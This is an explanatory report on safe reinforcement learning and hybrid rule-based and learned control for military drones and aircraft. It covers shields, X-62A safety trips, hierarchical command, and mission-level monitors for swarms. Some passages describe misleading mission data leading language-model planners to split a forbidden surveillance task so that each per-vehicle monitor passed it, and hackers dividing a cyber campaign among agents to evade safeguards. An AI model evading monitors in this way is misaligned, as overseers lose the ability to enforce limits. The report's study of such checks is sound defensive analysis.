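*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), estimates the probabilities from earlier flights or a simulator and allows for error in those estimates. Suppose 2 out of 100 practice flights along the border drifted over it. The estimated risk is 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. A shield with a 5 per cent limit would permit the flight if it used the 2 per cent estimate, but would block it if it used the highest value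 in the interval. If 20 out of 1,000 flights had drifted over, the interval would be about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, and the shield would permit the flight in either case.

In the researchers' experiments, shields built on plain estimates sometimes broke the safety limit. The robust shields stayed within it, and the policies earned more reward as the number of samples grew. For a military force, the main weakness is the source of the samples, because a thousand peacetime flights provide little evidence of how a drone drifts when an enemy is jamming its satellite navigation.

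*RECREG* covers rules that depend on what happened earlier, such as "don't descend over the village until the operator has approved it". A small program tracks whether approval has arrived. The system trains one policy to do the task and a backup policy to stay safe. At each step, it lets the task policy act only if the backup could still recover with a low enough risk. A total risk limit of 5 per cent over 120 steps would allow about 0.04 per cent per step. If the designer knows the probabilities, the guarantee applies from the start of training. If the system has to learn the risk directly, it becomes safe only as its estimates improve. *PROSH* also works without known probabilities, but its guarantee concerns average cost and depends on how accurately it has learned to predict that cost.

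#### When the shield blocks the warning

An absolute shield is one with no risk budget. The following table compares it with penalties and an average limit at zone Red.

| | Shortcut gains 8 points | Shortcut gains 12 points | Shortcut is the only way to warn in time and gains 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Penalty of 10 | Stays out | Enters | Enters |
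| Limit of 5 per cent, with λ at 9 | Stays out | Enters | Enters |
| Absolute shield | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |

In the last case, the absolute shield keeps the drone out of the zone and the battalion gets its warning late. If the North Atlantic Council meant the ban to hold whatever happened at the bridge, the shield has worked properly. A commander who thinks the ban is a mistake can request a change, and until then it is better for a drone not to decide the question itself. The drone can still help by reporting that it has lost sight of a column at the border, since the battalion commander could then move the reserve company early.

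*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that also enforces things a drone must eventually do, such as returning to sector B. An operator can adjust how strongly the shield pushes the drone towards these duties, for example to make a charging stop more urgent when the battery is low. However, "eventually" sets no deadline, so a warning could arrive after the enemy, too late to be useful. No shield can enforce two rules that contradict each other. If the drone can only give the warning by going through zone Red, somebody has to decide which rule takes precedence.

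Their shield works on a policy that has already been trained, and users can change its rules without retraining. This suits rules of engagement, which may change overnight. But a policy that has never trained with a shield may keep choosing actions the shield forbids. At the bridge, it might repeatedly fly up to the border after a truck, as the script did. A policy trained with the shield could learn that waiting where the road comes out brings a higher reward.

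An error in the rule is more serious in a shield than in a reward, because the policy can't override a shield. If a clerk enters the border 2 kilometres too far into friendly territory, no drone will watch that strip, however many enemy vehicles are in it. If the error is in the other direction, the drones will cross the real border without the shield detecting a breach. A second person should check the coordinates, and the software should record every action that the shield blocks. A hundred blocked actions at the same spot would suggest a faulty rule or a policy that needs retraining.

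Checks without a formal model are easier to build but can let unauthorised or unsafe actions through. Qin and colleagues tested a rule-checking layer for robots in 1,000 simulated trials, and it stopped 96 per cent of unauthorised actions. Permission granted at the start of a long action may also no longer be valid by the end. When conditions changed after an action had begun, robots without the layer always carried on unsafely, while those with it did so 22 per cent of the time.

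### Learned pilots in a fighter aircraft

The U.S. Air Force has flown learned policies under safety limits in the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. The policies came mainly from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which used dogfighting to test whether pilots could trust machines in combat.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI dogfighting policies learned by being rewarded for doing the right thing in billions of simulated runs, rather than from records of human pilots' fights. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team added one before the live dogfights.

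Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory in the programme, built the software that connected the policies to the aircraft. The laboratory also added training rules and safety protocols to the system and monitored them. Human pilots follow training rules in practice fights to avoid killing one another.

The aircraft also has a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that after a trip, things still look as if they are going wrong for a moment and then slowly improve. A trip takes control away from the policy, unlike a shield, which replaces one action and lets the policy continue. The safety pilot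 can also disconnect the policy at any time.

#### From simulated opponents to real ones

In December 2022, the team flew 12 tests against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four developers flew different policies without major problems, though the aircraft behaved somewhat differently than in simulation. AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, also flew its own policies in these tests and says they all stayed within the real airspace boundaries. Its team could change a policy after a flight and fly the new version within hours, because the safety trips protected the aircraft whichever policy was flying. This may be the biggest practical advantage of keeping limits separate from learning, since every new version would otherwise have needed a new safety review.

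The first dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot followed in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the programme's own account. The policies began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots never had to switch off a policy during the dogfights. The Debrief quotes Colonel James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, as saying that the learned policies did not violate the training rules during the campaign.

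This is good evidence that learned policies can fly a fast and dangerous task under strict limits, but weaker evidence of how reliably they do so. Even if Valpiani's statement covers all 21 flights, a policy that broke the limits on 13 per cent of flights would still have about a one in 20 chance of completing them all without a violation. Each version of the software also flew only some of the flights. Kohler doesn't report how many automatic safety trips occurred, so it's hard to tell how much of the good behaviour came from the policies themselves.

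The results don't reveal much about combat performance either, because officials declined to release the score. They also don't show that a policy can follow doctrine in general. A computer can easily check distance, altitude and load many times a second, but a principle such as "keep the enemy in sight unless something more important comes up" is much harder to check.

In May 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the front seat while policies responded to a simulated threat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. The safety pilot could have taken over, but a drone has nobody who can, so its backup manoeuvre has to work without human help.

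#### A gentler limit

In September 2024, engineers tested a system on the X-62A that adjusts a pilot's commands instead of disconnecting the pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here λ is the backup's share of control (not the multiplier above), h is the remaining safety margin, and β sets how early the system intervenes. The software finds h by repeatedly predicting what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. With β = 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control when the margin is 3, 37 per cent when it is 1, and all of it when the margin reaches 0.

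Over five flights, human pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and load. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly past both limits. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests. In the load test, where the system simply limited the pilot's command to between 0.2 and 4 g, the aircraft exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because it took a moment to respond. The excess did no harm, but a similar delay at zone Red could put a drone across a border. Designers should therefore set the shield's limit some way inside the real one.

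The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft model without wind. The system flew only with human pilots, though it can supervise a learned policy in the same way. In an earlier simulation of the X-62A, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related method to keep a controller trained by reinforcement learning from flying too close to other aircraft or outside set boundaries.

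#### Live sensors and new limits

The dogfights did not test whether policies could cope with real sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed this among the X-62A's limitations, along with uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. In April 2026, policies on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights.

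In a parallel programme that month, the school tested improved safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. These rules are closer to what the battalion commander needs than the old safety trips, because zone Red is set for a particular mission, not built into the aircraft's design. Kohler gives no results for them. The next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and modern data links.

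Getting permission to use such aircraft routinely is a separate difficulty. In Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), Valpiani said there was no route to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning. The X-62A flights avoided the problem because the safety trips and the pilot did not depend on the policy. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept an automatic shield in place of the pilot.

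### Turning a policy into readable rules

A shield limits a policy's actions but doesn't explain them. An officer may also want to know why the drones keep leaving a road unwatched, and nobody can find the reason by inspecting the neural network. Engineers can try to approximate the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

They begin by running the trained policy in the simulator and recording what each drone observed and did. A standard program then finds the questions that best predict the actions. Next, the engineers let the tree fly the drones. It will make mistakes and get into situations that the policy never met, so they record what the policy would have done there, add these examples to the data and build a new tree. After several rounds, they compare the tree's mission score with the policy's and measure how often the two agree:

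agreement = (situations where both choose the same action) / (all recorded situations)

High agreement between the tree and the policy can be misleading. A drone that chooses once a second makes 7,200 choices in a two-hour watch. If only 100 of those choices are to report or follow vehicles, a tree that never reports anything could still agree with the policy 98.6 per cent of the time. One remedy is to weight each situation by how much the wrong action would harm the mission. Missing a column of vehicles would then count far more than turning a few seconds late over an empty field.

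The engineers' guarantees depend on whether the tree or the network controls the drones. If the tree does, an officer can read the rules the drones will follow, and software can check every branch for entry into zone Red. If the network does, the tree only describes the network's behaviour and may be wrong in the cases where the officer relies on it.

Using a decision tree in place of the learned policy usually means giving up some performance. A tree with 5 levels of questions has at most 32 endings, few enough for an officer to read easily, but it may be too simple to copy a good policy. A tree with 10 levels can have 1,024 endings, which is too many for the officer to check without relying on the engineers. Trees also need meaningful inputs, such as the answer to "Is a vehicle moving towards the bridge?" Another neural network probably has to answer that question from the camera image,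 and the tree doesn't make that network any easier to understand.

The officer can now compare the rules with doctrine and correct them. Suppose one branch reads, "if a single truck is in view and no other drone is watching the sector, report the truck and resume the search". This contradicts the advice to keep an enemy in sight, but an officer who deleted the branch to match doctrine would bring back the fault that let an enemy lure the drones away with a few trucks. Each correction should therefore be tested in the simulator before it is loaded onto the drones. A branch that keeps outperforming the action doctrine recommends is worth showing to the people who write the doctrine.

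## Which level of command should follow rules, and which should learn?

Designers can also combine rules and learning by using rules at one level of command and learning at another. In one experiment, learned managers directing scripted units did much better than scripted units alone. In another, learned units seemed to fight more reliably when doctrine-based rules had set up the battle for them. The two experiments used different games and opponents, so comparing them doesn't show which arrangement is better. The choice probably depends more on which decisions people need to check and which parts of a battle a simulator models accurately.

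### Decisions that last for many steps

Both arrangements need a way for one level to direct another. The usual one is the options framework, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An *option* is a course of action that can last for many steps, such as "search sector B". A higher policy chooses an option, a lower behaviour carries it out, and the higher policy chooses again when the option ends. Formally, an option has three parts:

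o = (I, π, β)

Here I is the set of situations in which the option can start, π is the behaviour that carries it out, and β(s) is the probability that the option ends in situation s. At the bridge, a drone could start "search sector B" whenever its battery is above 50 per cent. Under π, the drone would fly to the sector and follow a search pattern. The probability β would be 0 until ten minutes had passed, a vehicle came into view or the battery fell below 20 per cent, and then 1. Engineers can script or train the behaviour, and they have the same choice for the policy that picks the options.

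If they train the higher policy, the program has to credit each option with everything that happened while it ran. For an option that lasted k steps, it first adds up the discounted rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁

It then adjusts Q(s, o), its estimate of the total reward that follows from choosing option o in situation s:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here s′ is the situation when the option ends, the maximum is over the options o′ available then, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose each step is one minute, γ is 0.99, and a drone searching sector B earns 10 points for a timely report in the tenth minute. R is then 0.99⁹ × 10, or about 9.1. If the program estimates that another 5 points will follow, it moves its estimate for the option towards 9.1 + 0.99¹⁰ × 5, or about 13.7. One adjustment therefore credits a decision made ten minutes before the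 report. A program learning about one-minute actions would typically have to pass that credit back through ten estimates.

Options also make it easier to discover useful behaviour. If sector B is five minutes away and a drone chooses a direction every second, it needs 300 sensible choices in a row to get there, and a random policy will almost never do that. If the policy instead chooses at random among four options, one of which is "search sector B", it will pick that option one time in four.

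But a fixed set of options can exclude the best plan. Suppose one drone hovering over a ridge could watch the roads through both sectors while the others recharged. If no option includes hovering over the ridge, the higher policy can't learn to do it, however long it trains. More generally, Black and Darken (2024) acknowledge in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* that the best solution within a hierarchy may not be the best solution to the original task.

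### Learned managers over scripted units

*A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) puts learned managers in charge of scripted units in Atlatl, a simple turn-based combat simulation. Two sides with six or nine units each fight on a board of 100 hexagons and score points for damaging enemy units and holding cities. Under the basic script, a unit attacks an enemy if one is within range. Otherwise, it moves according to how close it is to cities and enemy units, and which side is stronger.

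In the hybrid version, each manager directs three units by choosing one of 49 objective areas, laid out in a 7-by-7 grid. Each area is a central hexagon and the two rings around it, or 19 hexagons unless the edge of the board cuts it off. The units head for the area, stopping to attack any enemy that comes within range. Once inside, they follow the basic script but use only information about that area. The manager chooses a new area when all its surviving units have arrived.

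This greatly reduces what the program has to learn. Nine units that can each stay still or move to one of six neighbouring hexagons have 7⁹ (about 40 million) possible combinations of moves each turn. Three managers have 49³ (about 118,000) combinations of areas, and they choose less often.

At each decision, a manager receives the reward

max(R − P, 0) × (current strength / original strength) + B

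where R is the score its units have earned. P is 25 if the manager picks the same area as another manager and 0 otherwise, and B is a bonus of 25 at the end of the game. A manager whose units have earned 60 points and kept 80 per cent of their strength gets 48. If it duplicates another manager's area, it gets 28.

The penalty is meant to spread the groups out unless concentrating them is very valuable, but in two cases it doesn't discourage overlap. The reward before the bonus can't fall below zero, so a manager whose units have lost more points than they have earned gets nothing whether or not it duplicates an area. The penalty also applies only to identical areas, so two managers can choose areas with adjacent centres, which share 14 of their 19 hexagons, without being penalised.

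Black and Darken trained managers with five random seeds, each generating ten scenarios. They also trained policies to control individual units directly. They ran 100,000 games for each version and seed, always against the basic script.

| Seed | Script alone | Learning alone | Hybrid | Hybrid's gain over script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 | 712.0 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 | 734.8 |
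| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 | 418.3 |
| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 | 130.5 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1,051.1 | 493.1 | 230.2 |
| Published mean | −0.9 | −603.4 | 490.0 | 490.9 |

The hybrid won on every seed. Its mean score of 490 is about what a side earns by holding the only city for 20 of the game's 40 phases. The published figures contain an error somewhere, because the script's five scores average about 45, not the reported −0.9. Using 45 would reduce the hybrid's average gain over the script to 445 points, which is still large.

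The gain varies a lot between seeds. The hybrid barely broke even on the fourth, but the script also did worst there, so those scenarios may have been hard for Blue, the side being tested. Scores also varied between games on the same seed. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 760 to 1,080 points for the hybrid, which is larger than its average advantage.

It is also unclear how well the managers would do on other maps or against other opponents. Black and Darken tested them on the same scenario seeds they had trained on, so the managers may have learned which areas were good on those maps. Running 100,000 games makes the averages precise but doesn't add new terrain. The managers faced only one opponent, which was scripted, and a manager that learns to beat one script might do badly against a person.

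The result for learning alone is less informative. Black and Darken expected a poor result, because their earlier successes with this approach were on boards no larger than 5 by 5. Both kinds of policy trained for 10 million steps and were still improving when training stopped. If a step is one decision, as is usual, the managers also trained on many more games, because each of their decisions covered several moves by three units.

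The experiment also had no scripted manager for comparison. Moving units in groups of three may help no matter who chooses the destination, and a simple rule such as "send one group to each city and keep the rest nearby" might have produced much of the gain. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the 445 points came from learning and how much from the hierarchy.

The rule for ending an option also has a drawback. A unit on its way to an area stops to fight any enemy in range, and the manager can't choose again until that unit arrives or drops out of the game. One unit in a long fight can therefore leave the other two waiting in an area that no longer matters. Black and Darken see an advantage in these long decisions, because longer decisions make it easier to link rewards to choices and keep managers from constantly switching options. An extra condition, such as ending the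 option when an enemy takes a city, would let a manager react sooner.

### A doctrinal opening and a learned battle

In an earlier experiment at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues used doctrine to set up a battle and reinforcement learning to fight it (*Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, 2021). They based the battle on the envelopment, in which one group holds the enemy's attention from the front while another goes round to attack from the side or rear. Eight soldiers on each side fought in StarCraft II, on a map where two hills blocked movement and fire. Reinforcement learning controlled one side, and the game's built-in software controlled the enemy.

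Basak and colleagues used doctrine in two ways. In the first, doctrine only set the starting positions of the two groups, and learned policies controlled every move. In the second, a script also moved the groups through the opening of the envelopment, and learned policies took over when the groups reached their positions. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies without doctrine, with all eight soldiers starting together.

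Most of these battles took place under "fog of war", which here affected only the enemy. When a soldier tripped a sensor, the enemy became aware of only that soldier's group, whereas without fog it became aware of both groups. Basak and colleagues trained ten policies for each condition.

| Use of doctrine | Fog | Average win rate | Average own losses, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.70 | 2.37 |
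| Starting positions | Yes | 0.91 | 2.12 |
| Starting positions and opening manoeuvre | Yes | 0.925 | 2.80 |
| Starting positions | No | 1.00 | 1.76 |

The perfect win rate is not comparable with the result for learning alone, because the fog was different. With fog in both cases, doctrinal starting positions raised the win rate from 0.70 to 0.91. Ten policies are too few to be sure of this improvement, as the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −16 to +59 percentage points.

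Of the 20 policies trained with doctrine under fog, 16 won all their battles, which is only slightly better than seven of the ten trained without doctrine. The unsuccessful policies differed more. The three trained without doctrine learned to do nothing and won hardly any battles. One of those trained with doctrine won only about 30 per cent of its battles, but it killed seven of the eight enemy soldiers on average and usually ran out of time.

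The three idle policies also lost no soldiers, the best casualty figures in the experiment. If their losses were exactly zero, the other seven policies trained without doctrine must have lost about 3.4 soldiers per battle, more than the average in any doctrinal condition. Low losses can be a sign of failure, as with Corbett's squad, which survived by never fighting the enemy.

Adding more doctrine did not clearly improve results. Scripting the opening as well as the starting positions raised the win rate by about one percentage point, but losses were higher. The successful policies trained without doctrine reached their final win rate sooner than those trained with it, so doctrine's main benefit may have been preventing the worst failures.

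Doctrine alone was not enough either. A fully scripted envelopment won every battle when its soldiers had complete information and a longer firing range. Under the same range limits as the learned policies, it did worse than all of them.

This was a small experiment, and its learning method is now old. Basak and colleagues intended to replace the scripted opening with a trained policy next, because an enemy might attack while the groups were still moving into position.

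### Learning at both levels

In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained both levels for simulated dogfights between mixed teams of F-16 and A-4 aircraft. They first trained three flying policies for each type of aircraft: one to attack, one to get into position behind an enemy and one to keep away. They then kept these policies unchanged while training a commander policy to choose among them for each aircraft. Each choice lasted up to 15 steps, ending early if an aircraft was destroyed.

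The commander trained in three-against-three battles and, in testing, won 90 per cent of battles that size, 87 per cent with five aircraft on each side and 83 per cent with ten. Policies that learned to fight without a hierarchy won none. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the hierarchy, because those policies also did not get the gradually harder training that the flying policies received.

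The opponents are a better comparison, because their aircraft had the same flying policies but chose among them at random. In the ten-against-ten battles, the opponents were set to attack 70 per cent of the time, position themselves 20 per cent and keep away 10 per cent. The learned commander's figures were 72, 21 and 7 per cent. Despite these similar proportions, the learned commander won 83 per cent of the battles and lost 11 per cent, so most of its advantage probably came from choosing the right policy at the right moment.

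This is good evidence that higher-level decisions matter, but weaker evidence that they have to be learned, since a few rules, such as "keep away if an enemy is behind you", might also easily beat random choice.

An earlier two-dimensional version gives more reason to doubt that aircraft will follow orders. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), the commander could tell each aircraft to escape or to fight one of the two nearest enemies. The best version won 64 per cent of its battles, compared with 54 per cent for a similar version that couldn't choose the target. But in some battles, aircraft fled while the fight policy was controlling them, for example when they heavily outnumbered the enemy. The researchers suggest that the aircraft had too little training in such uneven battles.

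An order to escape could also mislead. Fleeing aircraft could still fire at and destroy enemy aircraft, because the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged this. A commander who ordered an escape to avoid provoking the enemy could therefore start a fight. The name of a learned behaviour describes what its designer hoped the policy would learn, so finding out what the policy does requires testing.

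Adding learned levels doesn't always help. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) developed a hierarchy that used reinforcement learning for commanders, managers and individual units. It did not improve performance in initial tests, unlike the hybrid with scripted units.

#### Switching between scripts and learned policies

A single level of command can also use both rules and learning. Black and Darken (2024) gave each unit several complete behaviours, some scripted and some learned. Before each action, a neural network for each behaviour predicts the final score if the unit's side keeps using that behaviour. The unit then uses the behaviour with the highest predicted score. This method scored 62.6 per cent better than the best single behaviour.

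The approach lets engineers add a new script without discarding the learned policies, and a poor behaviour does little harm if the networks predict its score correctly. But each prediction assumes a particular enemy behaviour, so the unit could choose badly against an unfamiliar enemy. Officers would also find it harder to predict whether a script or a learned policy will be in control at a given moment.

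#### Two tiers in training software

Companies are also interested in dividing the work. The programme of ITEC (2026), a military training and simulation conference, included a talk by the French company MASA on a "hybrid, two-tier AI architecture" for an autonomous chain of command in simulations. The architecture was meant to reduce the number of people needed to run computer-assisted exercises and to prepare simulations for comparing courses of action.

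The programme doesn't specify which tier learns. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *War-Game Simulation Software*, units in MASA's existing simulation, SWORD, follow expert-validated army doctrine. A learned tier above those units would resemble Black and Darken's design, but MASA could equally have used rules at both levels and another kind of AI to connect them.

### The case for rules at the top

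Top-level decisions express most of the commander's intent. At the bridge, the rule "keep at least one drone over each sector" states a priority that the battalion commander can read, approve and change in a minute. If a learned policy assigns the drones, that priority is implicit in its reward and training, and changing it may require retraining.

Rules at the top also fit mission command because they leave the method to subordinates. Flying a drone through gusts takes thousands of small corrections that would be impractical to write down as doctrine. A learned flying policy can make those corrections, while the written plan keeps the drone on the right task.

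Low-level skills are also often easier to practise in simulation, because attempts are short and the result is clear almost immediately. Engineers can check a flight simulator against real flights, but they have much less evidence about how an enemy commander would respond to a new plan. A policy that learns the plan in simulation may therefore just learn the weaknesses of the simulated enemy. Something similar happened in Basak's experiment, where the best policy trained without doctrine exploited the order in which the enemy software responded to sensors. The enemy chased soldiers who had moved to the rear, and the other soldiers shot at it as it approached.

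The main objection to putting rules at the top is that when a plan fails, a rule there can send every unit in the wrong direction at once. A scripted plan will continue unchanged unless its author foresaw the new situation, so learned units below it might fight very well in the wrong place. Some of Shattuck and Woods's company commanders similarly carried on with their plan after the situation changed.

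### The case for rules at the bottom

The first argument for scripting the lower level is that physical harm happens there. Managers choose areas, but units fire weapons and cross borders. Engineers can test a scripted behaviour separately and tell the commander what it will do before any manager uses it. A scripted "search sector B" also won't turn into an escape, as a learned version might if its training battles were too evenly matched.

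A learned manager is also easier to supervise than a learned pilot. Four drones that choose an action every second make 28,800 choices in a two-hour watch, far too many for anyone to review. If a manager instead gives each drone a new option every ten minutes, it makes 48 choices, or one every two and a half minutes on average. An operator could read "drone 2: search sector B" and reject it. They would still need to know where the other drones were and have time to think, so even this rate might be too high for someone with other duties.

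However, the operator can read the manager's choices without knowing the reasons for them. If the manager sends three drones to sector A, the operator can see the assignment but can't tell whether it is a response to something the manager detected or a mistake.

The scripts and the learning are only partly independent, although Black and Darken also argue that developers can change them separately. Suppose engineers rewrite "search sector B" so that a drone flies lower, uses more battery and can search for 40 minutes instead of 60. A manager trained with the old script will assign too few drones to the sector until the engineers retrain it. They can edit the script in an afternoon, but they have to test the two levels together again.

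The more serious objection is that scripted units have little initiative. Black and Darken describe their design as learning for the "where and when" and scripts for the "how", but mission command leaves the "how" to subordinates' judgement. If a scripted drone ignores boats because its rules cover only vehicles, the manager above it may never receive the information it needs to choose differently.

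For the bridge, a reasonable compromise would divide the work by type of decision. The commander's written goals and limits would govern both levels, and a shield on every drone would also check the ban on zone Red. A learned manager could propose which drone watches which sector, and tested scripts or ordinary autopilot software could fly the drones. This makes sense only if the manager does better than a simple written rota. With four drones and two sectors it may not, and then it isn't worth the extra difficulty of checking it. Learning would help more with 40 drones and a dozen sectors.

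### Winning without following the order

These studies measured combat success, not whether the units did what a commander wanted. In Black and Darken's game, the managers received no orders. They pursued a score that values cities and damage the same way in every game. A manager that captured a city would still score well even if its commander had decided to avoid a fight there.

Basak's policies show how a unit can win while departing from its plan. Doctrine put the two groups in position for an envelopment, but the policies that controlled every move usually learned an ambush instead. The group in front drew the enemy back past a hill, where the other group was waiting. All ten policies trained without fog did this, as did seven of the ten trained under fog with the same starting positions. The ambush was a good tactic for destroying the enemy, but it would not have satisfied a commander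 who wanted the second group behind the enemy to block its retreat. The win rate would be the same whichever the commander wanted.

As in the Tiger Claw experiments, the researchers who set the rewards also made choices that should belong to a commander. Basak and colleagues gave 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, with no penalty for their own losses, so a policy that won with one survivor earned as much as one that won with eight. In the two-dimensional air battles, Selmonaj and colleagues tried penalising both the aircraft that fired on its own side and the aircraft it hit. Friendly fire fell slightly, but more battles ended in draws, so they kept the original reward. They concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. That may be true in their simulation, but a commander should decide how many of their own aircraft to risk for a quicker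 win.

To test whether a hybrid follows intent, researchers could add an order to the managers' input and train the managers to respond to it. They could then keep the scenario the same and change the order, for example from "take the city as early as possible" to "keep the force intact until reinforcements arrive". The test should cover all four combinations of scripted and learned managers with scripted and learned units.

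## How can many autonomous units be kept consistent with one order?

Suppose the battalion commander limits the whole bridge mission to 100 units of radio emissions an hour, because an enemy can find drones by their radio signals. The software on each of the four drones limits that drone to 30. If each drone emits 28, all four stay within their own limits, but together they emit 112 and break the order. A shield on each drone would not prevent this, because it has no data on the other three drones' emissions.

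Cutting each drone's limit to 25 would keep the total within 100, but it would waste much of the budget. A drone sending video of a column might need 40 units while the other three need only 10 each. That adds up to 70, yet the limit of 25 would cut off the video. A better rule would give each drone a fixed allowance of 15 and let the ground station hand out the remaining 40 on request. The total then can't exceed 100 even if every radio link fails, because a drone out of contact can use only what it already has.

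Other parts of an order are harder to divide among units. For example, whether each sector has at least one drone over it depends on the positions of all four drones. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, observes that the safety properties of single AI agents often don't carry over to groups. In one of his examples, hackers got around safeguards by dividing a cyber campaign among several agents.

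### Rules for the whole mission

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to check a group's combined behaviour. In the simulation, three drones and a ground vehicle had to watch two sectors, stay out of a restricted zone, and avoid building a complete intelligence profile of a protected site without approval. Language models planned the tasks, and conventional software controlled the vehicles.

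Monitors checked the mission at three levels. A platform monitor on each vehicle checked that vehicle's own limits. A squad monitor combined the reports of nearby vehicles, and a mission monitor checked three kinds of rule that apply to the whole group.

| Joint rule | What counts as a breach | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden combination | The vehicles together collect every part of a prohibited set without approval | Each vehicle collected one of the four parts of the site's profile |
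| Shared budget | Total emissions over a set period exceed the mission's limit | No vehicle sent more than 300 bytes, but the total was too high |
| Prior authorisation | A vehicle enters a restricted zone that nobody has recently approved it to enter | One drone entered without approval |

The budget rule, for example, detects a breach when

Σ emit(a, [t − W, t]) > B

where emit is the amount that vehicle a sent during the last W minutes, the sum covers all the vehicles, and B is the mission's budget. At the bridge, the sum is 112 and B is 100.

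Misleading text in the mission data caused the planners to divide the forbidden task among the vehicles. Each vehicle's share was permitted, so all four platform monitors reported compliance. The mission monitor detected all three breaches and identified the vehicles responsible.

Platform limits are still useful. In another test, each vehicle was limited to 500 bytes and the mission to 900, and the vehicles sent 1,200 bytes in total. The platform monitors detected the breach when two vehicles sent 600 bytes each. When three or more vehicles shared the total, each stayed within its own limit, but the mission monitor detected that the group had exceeded the mission limit.

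Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the mission monitor took 1.2 milliseconds to check 1,000 vehicles. Writing the rules is harder, because the monitor can't detect a harmful combination that nobody has listed. It can also miss a listed one if the vehicles work slowly. If they collect the four parts 20 minutes apart, the job takes an hour, and a monitor that checks only the previous 30 minutes never finds all four together.

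The monitor also detects a forbidden combination only after a vehicle has collected the last part. To prevent the breach, vehicles would have to ask permission before collecting anything on the list, which they could do only while their radios worked.

### Why a missing report means "unknown"

Suppose three of the bridge drones report emissions of 28 and the fourth sends no report. A monitor that counts the missing report as zero gets a total of 84 and reports to the commander that the mission is within budget. But if the fourth drone also emitted 28, the mission is over budget, so the monitor should report the status as "unknown".

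A missing report doesn't always matter. If the first three drones had reported 35 each because their limits had failed, the total would already be 105, and the fourth report couldn't lower it. If they had reported 20 each, the total could be at most 90, provided the fourth drone's own limit of 30 was working. Kekatos and colleagues use a simpler and more cautious rule. If any relevant report is missing, the result is "unknown" unless the remaining reports prove a breach.

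To apply this rule, the system must detect missing reports. It numbers each vehicle's reports, so if number 16 follows number 14, number 15 has been lost. A clock at the mission's base keeps running when vehicles stop reporting, which lets the system distinguish a jammed vehicle from one with nothing to report. The researchers compared three arrangements with no faults, with one report lost, and with one vehicle jammed.

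| Arrangement | No faults | One report lost | One vehicle jammed | False all-clears in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform monitors only | 0 of 3 breaches found | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Mission monitor that ignores gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Mission monitor that tracks gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

Both mission monitors found the same breaches, but the one that ignored gaps also gave three false all-clears. In those three cases, the other monitor warned the commander that it could not determine whether a breach had occurred. Removing the numbering brought back one of the false all-clears, and removing the clock brought back the other two.

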